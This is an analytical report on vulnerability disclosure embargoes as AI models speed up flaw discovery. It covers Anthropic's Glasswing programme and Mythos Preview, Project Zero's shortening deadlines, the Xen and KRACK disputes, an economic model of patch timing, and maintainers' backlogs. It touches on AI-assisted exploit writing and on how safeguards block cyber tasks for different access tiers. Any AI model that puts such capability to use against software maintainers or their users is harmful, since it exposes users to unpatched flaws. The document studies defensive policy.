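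Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese companies, whereas Xen's list includes three. Xen shares information about flaws in its software, and those flaws expose Alibaba's customers whether or not anyone trusts Alibaba. Leaving Alibaba out would only reduce the risk of a leak. Anthropic shares a model, which a Chinese company could use to attack other people's software as well as defend its own, so Anthropic has more reason to exclude Chinese companies. But many people outside China use these companies' products, and they lose protection too.

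### Too little access and too many reports

A software maker without early access can't use the model to search its own code, so it may miss flaws that attackers will find later. Organisations that do have the model may also report flaws faster than the maker can repair them. Open-source maintainers have complained mostly about the second problem, and some asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

Giving the maker access solves the first problem but can make the second worse. Suppose a small company can fix five flaws a month but receives reports of 15. Its backlog grows by ten a month, and after half a year outsiders know of 60 flaws that it hasn't fixed. Access to the model then doubles its repairs to ten a month. If its own searches also turn up ten more flaws a month, it has 25 new flaws to fix each month, and the backlog grows by 15 a month instead of ten.

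The company isn't necessarily worse off, because those extra flaws existed before it found them. It can also use the model to discard false reports and start with the most dangerous flaws. But without people to check the patches, more access will mostly give it a better list of unfixed flaws. If it uses the model to fix reported flaws faster but not to search for new ones, its backlog growth slows to five a month. A small company may sensibly use the model this way until it catches up.

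Deadlines add to the pressure. If all 15 monthly reports came from Anthropic and described serious flaws, at least ten of the flaws each month would still be unpatched at the 30-day limit that starts in 2027. The 14-day extension can help with one difficult repair, but not with a growing backlog. Anthropic's practice of agreeing with maintainers on a pace for reports is more useful here, but nobody is fixing the flaws it hasn't reported yet.

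Xen's wider list didn't create this problem because members received one advisory at a time, normally with a finished patch, and had two weeks to install it. An access programme can produce findings much faster, and the product's maker usually has to check each one.

### Help for those outside

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered three main kinds of help to defenders who don't have full access. The first is tools that search code but don't let users freely direct the most capable model. These include Claude Security and the free scans for open-source projects. In June Anthropic also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help Glasswing's partners find flaws.

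These tools address the first harm, but the free scans can add to the second, because maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

The second kind of help is money, which both companies' funds provide as credits for using their models. Credits help maintainers who can't afford the searches or who want a model to draft patches, but they don't pay volunteers for the time spent reading those drafts. A grant for maintainers' time would do more to reduce the second harm, even if it paid for fewer searches.

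The third kind is help with triage, which means sorting real and urgent reports from the rest. In June Anthropic was discussing with outside organisations how to review and patch many more open-source flaws, and was working on reports that maintainers could act on more easily. Akrites, the shared response team for open-source projects, most directly addresses the shortage of people. One expert in difficult disclosures can help several projects, most of which couldn't employ one themselves.

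In early November, Anthropic knew of about one open-source patch for every eight reports. That low rate is weak evidence about whether the free scans work, because they had begun less than four weeks earlier.

More encouragingly, Mosk found that Glasswing members published many more flaws without taking longer to fix them. But those members were mostly large technology companies with their own security staff, and the result may not hold for a project run by two volunteers. The fairest test would compare similar small projects with and without help, counting how many serious flaws each repaired and how long its users waited for the patches. The amount of credit handed out, or the number of flaws found, can rise without making those users any safer.

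## Disputes over when an embargo should end

A maintainer with a backlog usually wants a long embargo for more time to write and test patches, while a vendor that finished early wants a short one because its customers are exposed to a flaw it could already have fixed. Jackson reported that several members of Xen's embargo in the spring of 2012 thought two weeks was too short, while others were ready in that time and were disappointed when the wait grew to eight weeks.

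Each company was looking after its own customers. But the risk of a leak or rediscovery grows with each day of delay, and a vendor that gets more time bears only part of that risk. The rest falls on other companies' customers, including those of companies that never asked for a delay.

### Why a vendor takes too long

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built an economic model of this problem. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets the date on which a flaw will become public, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. A simplified version of the model needs six symbols:

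- *T* is the deadline, counted in days from the report.
- *t* is the day on which the vendor releases the patch.
- *C* is what the patch costs the vendor, which is more if the vendor hurries.
- *a* is users' expected loss per day while the flaw is secret, from attackers who find it anyway.
- *b* is their expected loss per day once the flaw is public and has no patch. It is larger than *a*.
- *λ* is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales.

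If the vendor meets the deadline, users lose *a* × *t*. If it misses the deadline, they lose

*L* = *a* × *T* + *b* × (*t* − *T*).

The first part comes from attacks during secrecy and the second from attacks on unpatched users after publication. This version leaves out further attacks on people who install the patch late. Society does best when *C* + *L* is as small as possible, but the vendor tries to minimise *C* + *λL*. Since *λ* is less than 1, the vendor waits too long.

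Suppose the patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so that a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and a patch in 30 days costs $120,000. Let *a* be $1,000, *b* $9,000 and *λ* a quarter. Without a deadline, each extra day costs users $1,000 but the vendor only $250. The vendor therefore waits until day 120, when a further day would save it less than $250. The best date for society is day 60, when the saving from a further day falls below $1,000.

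| Deadline | Patch released | Vendor's cost | Users' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 40 | $90,000 | $120,000 | $210,000 |

After the deadline, each day of delay costs the vendor $2,250 instead of $250, which is enough to make it meet a 90-day or 60-day deadline. It won't meet a 30-day deadline, because delivering ten days late is slightly cheaper than paying for the rush. Users then lose as much as they would with no deadline.

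The full model gives similar results. The vendor typically patches more slowly than is best for society, a shorter secret period makes it patch faster, and it sometimes releases the patch on the day of disclosure. Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose how good the patch is, and found that more time doesn't always produce a better one. Workarounds, such as switching off the faulty feature, justify a shorter deadline because some people can protect themselves once they know of the flaw. The shorter deadline can still raise total harm, presumably because earlier publication exposes everyone who can't use the workaround.

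If AI quadruples *a* by making rediscovery more likely, the best deadline in the example falls from 60 days to 40. A 30-day deadline would do no better than a 60-day one, because the vendor would still miss the 30-day deadline. If AI instead cuts the cost of writing and testing a patch to a quarter, the vendor can meet a 30-day deadline, which becomes the best choice. More rediscovery is therefore a reason to shorten deadlines, but only to a length that vendors can meet.

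### What deadlines have done to patching

Google's Project Zero has the longest public record of enforcing a disclosure deadline. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw (Project Zero, 2019). Under a 90-day deadline, one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another issued security updates twice as often.

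Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed another 238 in a 14-day extension for patches that were nearly ready, and Project Zero published 60 without a patch. One flaw in eight needed the extension, which suggests that many vendors timed their work to the deadline, as the model predicts.

The record has no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those with no deadline, so some of the speed may have come from changing the order in which companies fix flaws.

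Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page gives some evidence of whether vendors could meet a shorter limit. It lists each flaw the team reported in 2026 and how long the vendor took. FreeType, a small project that draws fonts, took between zero and four days, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took up to 101. Of the 74 reports that were at least 60 days old by 3 November, vendors had dealt with 32 within 60 days. Of the 84 that were at least 30 days old, they had dealt with 18 within 30 days. Six reports were still open past the 90-day deadline, five of them for flaws in Google's own Pixel phones or Android.

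If vendors had worked at the same pace, more than half of these flaws would have become public before they were fixed under a 60-day limit, and nearly four in five under a 30-day limit. Vendors were working towards 90 days, so they would presumably speed up if the limit were shorter, but they would have to be much faster to meet it.

### The deadlines in force

Ninety days became the usual limit largely through Project Zero's example. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120. The groups that coordinate Linux fixes allow much less time, and these periods are not all counted from the same event.

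| Rule | Clock starts | Usual limit in 2026 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days, whether or not there is a patch | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Report to the vendor | 90 days, with details about 45 days after a patch | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with details 30 days after a patch |
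| linux-distros | First message to the list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | Still 14 days in April 2026 |
| Linux kernel security team | A finished fix | 7 days, exceptionally 14 | Since spring 2026, reporters must treat flaws found with AI as public |

Until 13 November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to write a patch, and if they met the deadline, the team held back the details for another 30 days while people installed the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it.

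The new rule gives slow vendors less time before publication and, for now, gives fast ones more. Under the old rule, a flaw fixed on day 20 became public on day 50, and one fixed on day 90 became public on day 120. Now both become public on day 90, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication or somebody else reveals the details first. Once the limit is 30 days, nearly every vendor will have less time than under the old rule.

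Part of the reason was that the team, using AI, was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer argue with vendors about whether each one counted as fixed. A set date needs no negotiation, so software can enforce it. Flaws that attackers are already using still have a separate seven-day limit.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the length of its embargo. Anthropic will give vendors less time for serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor guide to timing because it affects how much harm an attacker can do, not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. In the economic model, though, harm matters as much as the likelihood of discovery, because *a* depends on both. Project Zero has less need to distinguish flaws by severity because it reports only those with a substantial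 effect on security.

Both organisations allow exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws that require a change to a published technical standard. Project Zero had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. One extension was for Meltdown and Spectre, and four were for flaws in Samsung's phone modems that took between 136 and 174 days.

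The linux-distros list is a private mailing list for the companies and projects that package Linux for users. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* tells people reporting flaws not to ask for an embargo longer than 14 days. Applicants for membership must show that they usually release fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication, because a slower distributor's users would gain little from a week or two of notice. According to Openwall, the list handled 44 embargoed reports in the first seven months of 2025. The median embargo lasted seven days and the longest 20. In March 2026, an embargo on flaws in AppArmor, a Linux security feature, also slightly exceeded the 14-day limit.

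Such short limits work best when somebody has already written the fix. If a reporter tells both the kernel's security team and linux-distros about a flaw on the first day, and the fix takes 20 days, the list's 14-day limit expires six days before the fix exists. The Linux kernel documentation therefore tells reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. After that, the kernel team will delay releasing the fix only for testing and for large rollouts that need coordination.

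Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, defended the list's policy but conceded that a 14-day embargo might be too short for processor flaws. These flaws also affect commercial operating systems, whose makers are used to longer embargoes and would object if Linux published first. Almost nobody had brought such a flaw to the list, which Solar Designer attributed to "a lot of luck".

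### The Xen extension of 2012

CVE-2012-0217, the flaw behind Xen's eight-week embargo, arose because Intel's processors handled an instruction differently from AMD's, whose design Intel had adopted. It affected Xen, FreeBSD and Windows. Linux developers had dealt with the same problem in 2006, but the 2006 advisories described it as a fault in Linux, so the makers of other systems had no reason to check their own.

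The discoverer told Xen and FreeBSD about the flaw on 9 April 2012. On 17 April Xen's security team sent patches to the members of its list and set publication for 1 May. Four days later the discoverer found that the flaw also affected a widely used commercial operating system, and suggested delaying publication. The team declined because its rules didn't provide for extensions, and because any member who missed the email about a new date might publish on the old one.

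On 28 April one member of the list asked for a delay. The team refused, so the member asked to be put in touch with all the others and proposed a conference call. Over the next two days it repeated the request, citing and sometimes exaggerating other members' support, and suggested an informal vote. The chief executives of several companies became involved. The member also put what Jackson calls "intense pressure" on the employers of people in the security team, without success.

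The member then approached the discoverer's employer. Thirteen hours before the planned publication, the discoverer asked Xen for a delay on behalf of "the organization who discovered this issue". The rules gave the discoverer control over the date and contained no other guidance on the matter, so the team concluded that it had to agree. It told the list about three hours before the scheduled time, and had no new date to give.

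US-CERT, the US government's response team, suggested ending the embargo on 12 June. Xen's team replied that this was far too late, and the same day it received the first signs of a leak. For two weeks the embargo had no agreed end. The team then demanded a date, and the discoverer confirmed 12 June. Xen published on that day, six weeks later than planned.

The extra time proved somewhat useful, for a reason nobody had given. In mid-May a member testing the patch found a separate problem with some AMD processors. While looking into it, the team realised that its patch for the original flaw was incomplete, and replaced it with a simpler one. If the team had published on 1 May, users would have installed a fix that didn't fully work. But people outside the list might have noticed the mistake sooner if they could have seen the patch.

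In Xen Project's blog post *Security vulnerabilities*, a member of the security team, giving a personal view, blamed "large and powerful corporations" for keeping a fix secret while their slow update processes caught up. The writer hoped the story would discourage readers from using the term "responsible disclosure" for an arrangement that left most installations exposed for months.

Beulich, the SUSE developer, told Jackson that letting the discoverer set the embargo's end date was neither open nor fair. He wanted the members to set it by consensus, with a short period for proposing changes, and to extend it only if a fix ran into trouble. But consensus among members would leave out the users waiting for the patch, and the 2012 campaign shows that one determined member can put heavy pressure on the others.

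Xen Project eventually gave the team, rather than the discoverer, control over any late change of date once the team has sent an advisory to the list. Members therefore have no reason to pressure the discoverer at that stage. The project's change log records a change in "embargo control" on 8 January 2026, so the rule probably took more than 13 years to adopt. The team's employers could still come under pressure, as they did in 2012, but several people at different companies are harder to sway than one discoverer. The discoverer still has a say in the initial schedule, which usually allows one working week to prepare the advisory and two more before publication.

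### OpenBSD and KRACK

KRACK, a set of attacks on the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, let someone within radio range read traffic that should have been encrypted. The dispute over it began with a project that wanted a shorter embargo, whereas one member in the Xen case wanted more time than the agreement allowed.

Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered the KRACK attacks, began telling vendors around 14 July 2017 and informed the OpenBSD project on 15 July. Publication was then planned for around the end of August. *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Cuza, 2017) quotes Vanhoef's account, in which Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that a programmer who writes a fix and "has to sit on it for a month" will find this very discouraging. As a compromise, Vanhoef allowed OpenBSD to patch the flaw silently.

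Meanwhile, vendors' replies convinced Vanhoef that the weakness lay in the protocol itself rather than in a few products. Because this meant far more vendors were affected than expected, he asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC sent a broad notice on 28 August, and publication moved to 16 October. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, two days after most vendors first heard of the problem and 47 days before publication.

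Vanhoef later regretted the compromise because anyone who studied the silent patch might have found the flaw. He decided that in future he would tell OpenBSD about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

jericho.blog lists KRACK among broken embargoes and says that OpenBSD published "without regard to other vendors". That doesn't fit Vanhoef's account, in which OpenBSD had his permission. Fichtner (2017), who works on the firewall software OPNsense, went further in the same email discussion. The patch came out at the end of August, when the original embargo was due to end, so Fichtner thought it was hardly a compromise to "allow" it. On this reading OpenBSD kept to its agreement, and the others changed the date.

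In a message that Turner (2017) quotes, Cuza complained that OpenBSD would now get information later because it was quick to patch, and was reminded of *Flash Boys*, Michael Lewis's book about stock traders who profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. The complaint has some merit, because a rule that delays notice to fast vendors gives them a reason to be slower. But late notice harms a fast vendor less than a slow one. OpenBSD could probably still have a patch ready on publication day, whereas FreeBSD's late notice of Meltdown left its users without one. OpenBSD's users lose the chance of being protected weeks before everybody else, but that early protection was what put other people at risk.

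Both disputes would have been less bitter if the parties had agreed beforehand on how to change the date. Vanhoef had to make one agreement with a few vendors and then another with many more, and it isn't clear that OpenBSD ever accepted the second.

### When the exploit follows the patch at once

Silvanovich argues for dropping the 30 days after a patch because attackers can now read patches so quickly. She calls zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She gives no measurements of that time, and few have been published. Carlini and colleagues' demonstration with Mythos Preview in April shows what a strong model can do with a public fix, but not how soon attackers typically exploit the flaw after a fix is released.

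If Silvanovich is right, withholding details after a patch has little value. Suppose the details are withheld for 30 days. If an attacker needs 14 days to work out an exploit from the patch alone, the delay gives users up to two weeks to install the patch. If the attacker needs one day, users gain one day at most, and for the remaining 29 days attackers understand the flaw while most defenders don't. She warns that the delay also creates "a false sense of secrecy", which may lead people to put off the update.

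Some Linux developers had been making this argument for years. In a 2022 debate about the linux-distros rules, a participant signing as Jason wrote that once a fix is in the public code, attackers who read code changes already know about the flaw. Jason thought that delaying the official announcement mainly helps marketing departments.

One reply is that attackers differ in skill. A criminal group may read patches, but many nuisance attackers wait for someone to publish a working exploit. The linux-distros rules allow for this by letting reporters hold back an exploit, ideally for about as long as someone else would need to write one. Reporters must still describe the flaw on publication day in enough detail for others to fix it, and Openwall encourages them to publish the exploit within 30 days. When a model that anyone may download, such as GLM 5.3, can produce exploits, the time needed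 to write one becomes very short. Anthropic has kept a 30-day wait before publishing full technical details, which makes more sense if most attackers are still slower than Silvanovich assumes.

#### Hints before the patch

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week, giving the vendor, the product and the deadline but nothing about the flaw. Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a component often has a fix long before the companies that use the component ship it, and that an early notice prompts those companies to start asking for it. Willis responded to the worry that this would help attackers by calling the notice "an alert, not a blueprint".

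A year later the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy found that AI agents could locate an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before the public patch was available. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. Willison agreed that such speed looked incompatible with the projects' embargoes.

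It is one person's experience with one flaw, and a rumour about what a flaw does reveals more than a product's name does. Still, Project Zero's list for 3 November showed 25 reports of unfixed flaws in the software that Apple's devices use to decode images. An attacker with a good model could search that software for any of the 25, since any one of them might be enough.

#### How far to shorten the wait

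The Linux kernel has gone furthest, with its rule that flaws found with AI count as public. When Torvalds proposed the rule in May 2026, Kroah-Hartman said he would "violently agree". Joshua Peisach objected that a flaw anyone could find is still hard to locate until someone points to it, and that announcing it early would draw attackers' attention. In reply, Tarreau (2026) described in *Documentation* asking a model running on a local machine to search the kernel's networking code for one class of flaw. Without any hint, the model found one that others had recently published.

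Peisach also asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a limited number of flaws. Tarreau replied that the developers update the rules as circumstances change. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* reports that Torvalds later merged the new guidelines. The guidelines still include a request not to post a working demonstration of the flaw in public, which partly addresses Peisach's objection. Tarreau thought withholding the demonstration would slow down unskilled attackers, who in his view do the most damage, but he thought criminals might already have known about the flaw for weeks.

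Commercial vendors were more cautious when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that if the deadline were cut suddenly, flaws would become public before they were fixed, while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that they might have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero partly accepted these concerns, so it spread the change over 14 months.

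It had also once argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because building a complete attack also takes other flaws and much skilled work. That argument is weaker now that models can do some of the work. A missed deadline therefore harms users more than it used to, which means a larger *b* in the economic model. A larger *b* puts more pressure on the vendor to meet the deadline, but it also means more harm if the vendor can't.

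The evidence on whether vendors can meet a 30-day limit is mixed. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably leaves out those that take longer to patch. Anthropic's suggested patches should help maintainers write fixes, but testing the fixes and getting them to users may take longer.

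When a flaw affects several vendors, the speed at which exploits can now be written is also a reason to hold a finished patch until the other vendors are ready, as Alder did for Birch. In 2017 OpenBSD's silent patch was public for 47 days, and apparently nobody worked out the flaw from it. A vendor that did the same today would be relying on nobody using a model to analyze the patch.

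## How long defenders need before a model's general release

An embargo normally ends when the vendors have a patch or their deadline passes. A developer that restricts a model has no single patch to wait for, because the model can find flaws in almost any software, so it needs another way to decide when to release the model. It could do so after a fixed period, once maintainers have patched a certain share of the flaws the model has found, once its safeguards are good enough, or once rivals have caught up and restriction protects hardly anyone.

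### Choosing an end point

If a developer announces that members will get a model 90 days before the public, members can plan around the date, and it is harder for one of them to campaign for a delay, as a company on Xen's list did in 2012. But a deadline for a single flaw works by pressuring the vendor, which knows about the flaw and can fix it, whereas most people who would need to hurry before a model's release don't know which of their flaws it can find. The date could also arrive before the safeguards work, or months after a rival has published an equivalent model.

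Tying the release to patches fits the purpose of the wait better, but somebody has to decide which flaws to count. By 22 May 2026 maintainers had patched 75 serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That was 14% of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, under 6% if the count includes another 827 it had confirmed but not yet reported, and 2% of the roughly 3,900 it expected its existing findings to yield. A developer could reach its target sooner by reporting fewer flaws or searching less. A few slow projects could also delay the release for everyone.

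Making general release depend on safeguards addresses the danger directly, since a model that reliably refuses to help attackers does little harm even if nobody has patched anything. Making it depend on what rivals offer also makes sense, because attackers who can get the same help elsewhere lose little when one developer refuses them. But neither condition sets a date, and the developer usually decides when it has met them. Because it earns money from a general release, it has a reason to judge itself leniently.

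### What Anthropic and OpenAI said and did

Anthropic made general release depend on safeguards. On 7 April it wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before users could safely have models of that class. It planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, which posed less risk. The only deadline it set was to report publicly on the project within 90 days. It never made rivals' progress a condition for release, though it often cited that progress as a reason to hurry.

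Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Under a 90-day rule, the public would have waited another 27 days.

Anthropic kept its promise about Mythos Preview, which never went on general release. Whether it kept to its rule for the wider class of models depends on what "good enough" means. A week before the release, Anthropic had said the safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. There is some later evidence of strength. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 security tasks on Opus 5.5, in which the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked every task at the first prompt. Members of Defense Access still had 46 of the 50 blocked. Red Team members had none blocked, and the model completed 34 tasks for them, as many as it did with no safeguards. The safeguards were still imprecise in October,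 when Anthropic wrote that those on its public models "block most cyber work".

OpenAI's rule had no waiting period. The public got GPT-5.5 two weeks before selected defenders got the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying users, limiting them to approved work and spotting misuse. It has roughly followed this plan, except in September, when defenders got GPT-6 Astra a few days before the public.

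Both companies therefore made access depend on their own progress, whereas an embargo normally depends on the progress of the people writing the fix. If Anthropic had waited for maintainers to patch half of the open-source flaws it had reported, it would still have been waiting in November, when they had patched 12%.

The restricted programme also stopped being temporary in October, when Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier and promised new models to all three tiers, which now include Mythos 5.2. The public got a model of the same class after nine weeks, but still needs approval to use it for most security work. Attackers got comparable help with writing exploits in August, when anyone could download GLM 5.3, and Anthropic could not have delayed that.

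### What maintainers fixed in the first weeks

Nine weeks would be a long head start if defenders could repair most of what they found in that time. Anthropic's figures for open-source software give the best public view of how far they got. The company had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and by 22 May the results looked like this:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 |
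| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those 530 | 75 |

The 530 includes 175 flaws that only the model had rated as serious, from reports that some maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. The last two rows are therefore not simply a subset of the row above them.

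People checked some of the findings the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as that serious. Anthropic estimates that all 6,202 findings with those ratings include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming the same 62% rate holds.

Most of the losses in the table come from a shortage of people. Reviewers had not yet looked at 4,450 of the findings the model rated serious. Once they confirm a flaw, somebody has to check whether it has already been fixed and write a detailed report, and then a maintainer has to design the patch.

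Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still well within the 90-day window. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself and probably misses some. Third, the reports added to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. They had been dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

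In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the findings but wrote that "almost none of them has been patched" and that there was "something fishy about the data". Anthropic's three reasons explain much of the gap, but they don't answer his other complaint, that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details behind them. That would be a serious weakness in a rule based on patches, because the developer would be the main source of the numbers used to decide when it could sell its model.

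### The count in November

Anthropic's latest figures are from 2 November. The comparison below covers flaws of every severity, so its totals are higher than those for serious flaws alone. The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard as it stood on 22 May.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
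| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, growing by almost 3,000. Under a release rule based only on the share patched, this would have counted as steady progress.

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, so most of the delay now comes after they answer. Anthropic also has a backlog. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or already known, but the company says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

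Critics count far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217, only 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its post is the latest in a critical series by Garrity. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 is the number of flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released patch. The better measure of what maintainers have repaired is 629.

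VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to about 1,650 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the jump is weak evidence of what outsiders were doing. It does suggest that maintainers wasted work, because Anthropic had already sent them many of these reports before finding that they were duplicates.

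Maintainers may have wasted considerable work on duplicate reports. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). A month later Anthropic counted 3,225 such reports, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If duplicates account for most of the difference, about a third of the unchecked reports described a flaw that Anthropic had already found.

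### Working through the backlog

Fixing the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected in May would take maintainers 52 months at a rate of 75 a month, so they would finish in September 2030. At 750 a month, they would need about five months.

Both rates are only illustrations. The slower rate, 75 a month, uses the total number of serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by 22 May, not a monthly count, and the faster rate, 750 a month, is ten times that. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds any more flaws. But the slower rate turned out to be closer to what happened. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched another 532 flaws of all severities, or about 100 a month.

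With a head start of nine weeks, maintainers working at the same rate of 75 fixes a month would fix about 155 of the 3,900 flaws before the general release, or 4%. At 750 a month, they would fix about 1,550, or 40%. Doubling the head start at the slower rate would protect users from about another 155 flaws, while fixing flaws ten times faster would protect them from about 1,400 more without a longer wait.

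More access would add much less. Let *f* be the number of flaws that maintainers learn about each month, *c* the number they can fix each month, and *H* the length of the head start in months. If they start with no backlog, the number they fix before the release is roughly

*H* × min(*f*, *c*).

Since May, maintainers have learned of about 650 flaws a month from Anthropic alone and fixed about 100. Giving the model to more people who search for flaws raises *f*, which is already far above *c*, so it doesn't change the result. The formula treats hundreds of projects as one, and some of them surely have time to spare. Those projects need access, as does a company with idle engineers and no good model. Across open-source software as a whole, though, how much a head start helps depends more on the capacity to fix flaws than on access.

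Finding flaws is also getting easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October 2026, human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked only about 6,000 of Anthropic's 29,000 candidate flaws.

A model can also raise *c* by writing patches, and many of Glasswing's partners use it this way. A person still has to review the patches. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

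### Companies with staff and projects with volunteers

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. It was also nearly three times as many as the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had together patched from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, and it didn't have to wait for an outside report.

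Cloudflare, whose network carries a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs with the model, and the team that found them judged that it had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

All of these companies had both early access and staff, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sold to business customers, offers a better comparison. In its first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Open-source maintainers had findings from a stronger model and had patched 97. The two groups' flaws probably differed in seriousness, and a company fixing its own code can skip the disclosure process. Still,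 people with time to use a weaker model patched far more flaws.

The data-transfer program curl shows how a small project can spend its time checking reports that turn out to be wrong. In May its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview, only one of which turned out to be a flaw, and a low-severity one. By November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine. Anthropic's figure of 94% real findings covers only those that outside firms had reviewed, so curl's results don't contradict it, but they do show how much work the reviewers were saving maintainers.

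Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This in effect ends the embargo for those flaws, along with the head start it gave defenders.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws than Anthropic's. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of them have been fixed. The average number of reports per project is nearly the same, at eight for Cornelißen and about seven and a half for Anthropic. Cornelißen attributes the fix rate to the careful checking and reproducible evidence that come with each report. That is plausible, but the projects may also have been easier to work with, and Cornelißen has a reason to praise the method.

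Anthropic appears to have reached a similar conclusion about who can cope with unchecked reports. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the free service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and that many others are overwhelmed. The projects with the least capacity therefore have to keep waiting for human-checked reports, which take longer to arrive.

### From a written patch to an installed one

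Anthropic's 629 patches are fixes that maintainers have released, but the company notes that users may not have widely installed them. The gap between releasing a fix and installing it is small for Cloudflare, because it runs the systems it repairs. A volunteer who fixes a library has to wait for other companies to adopt the new version, and then for their customers to update.

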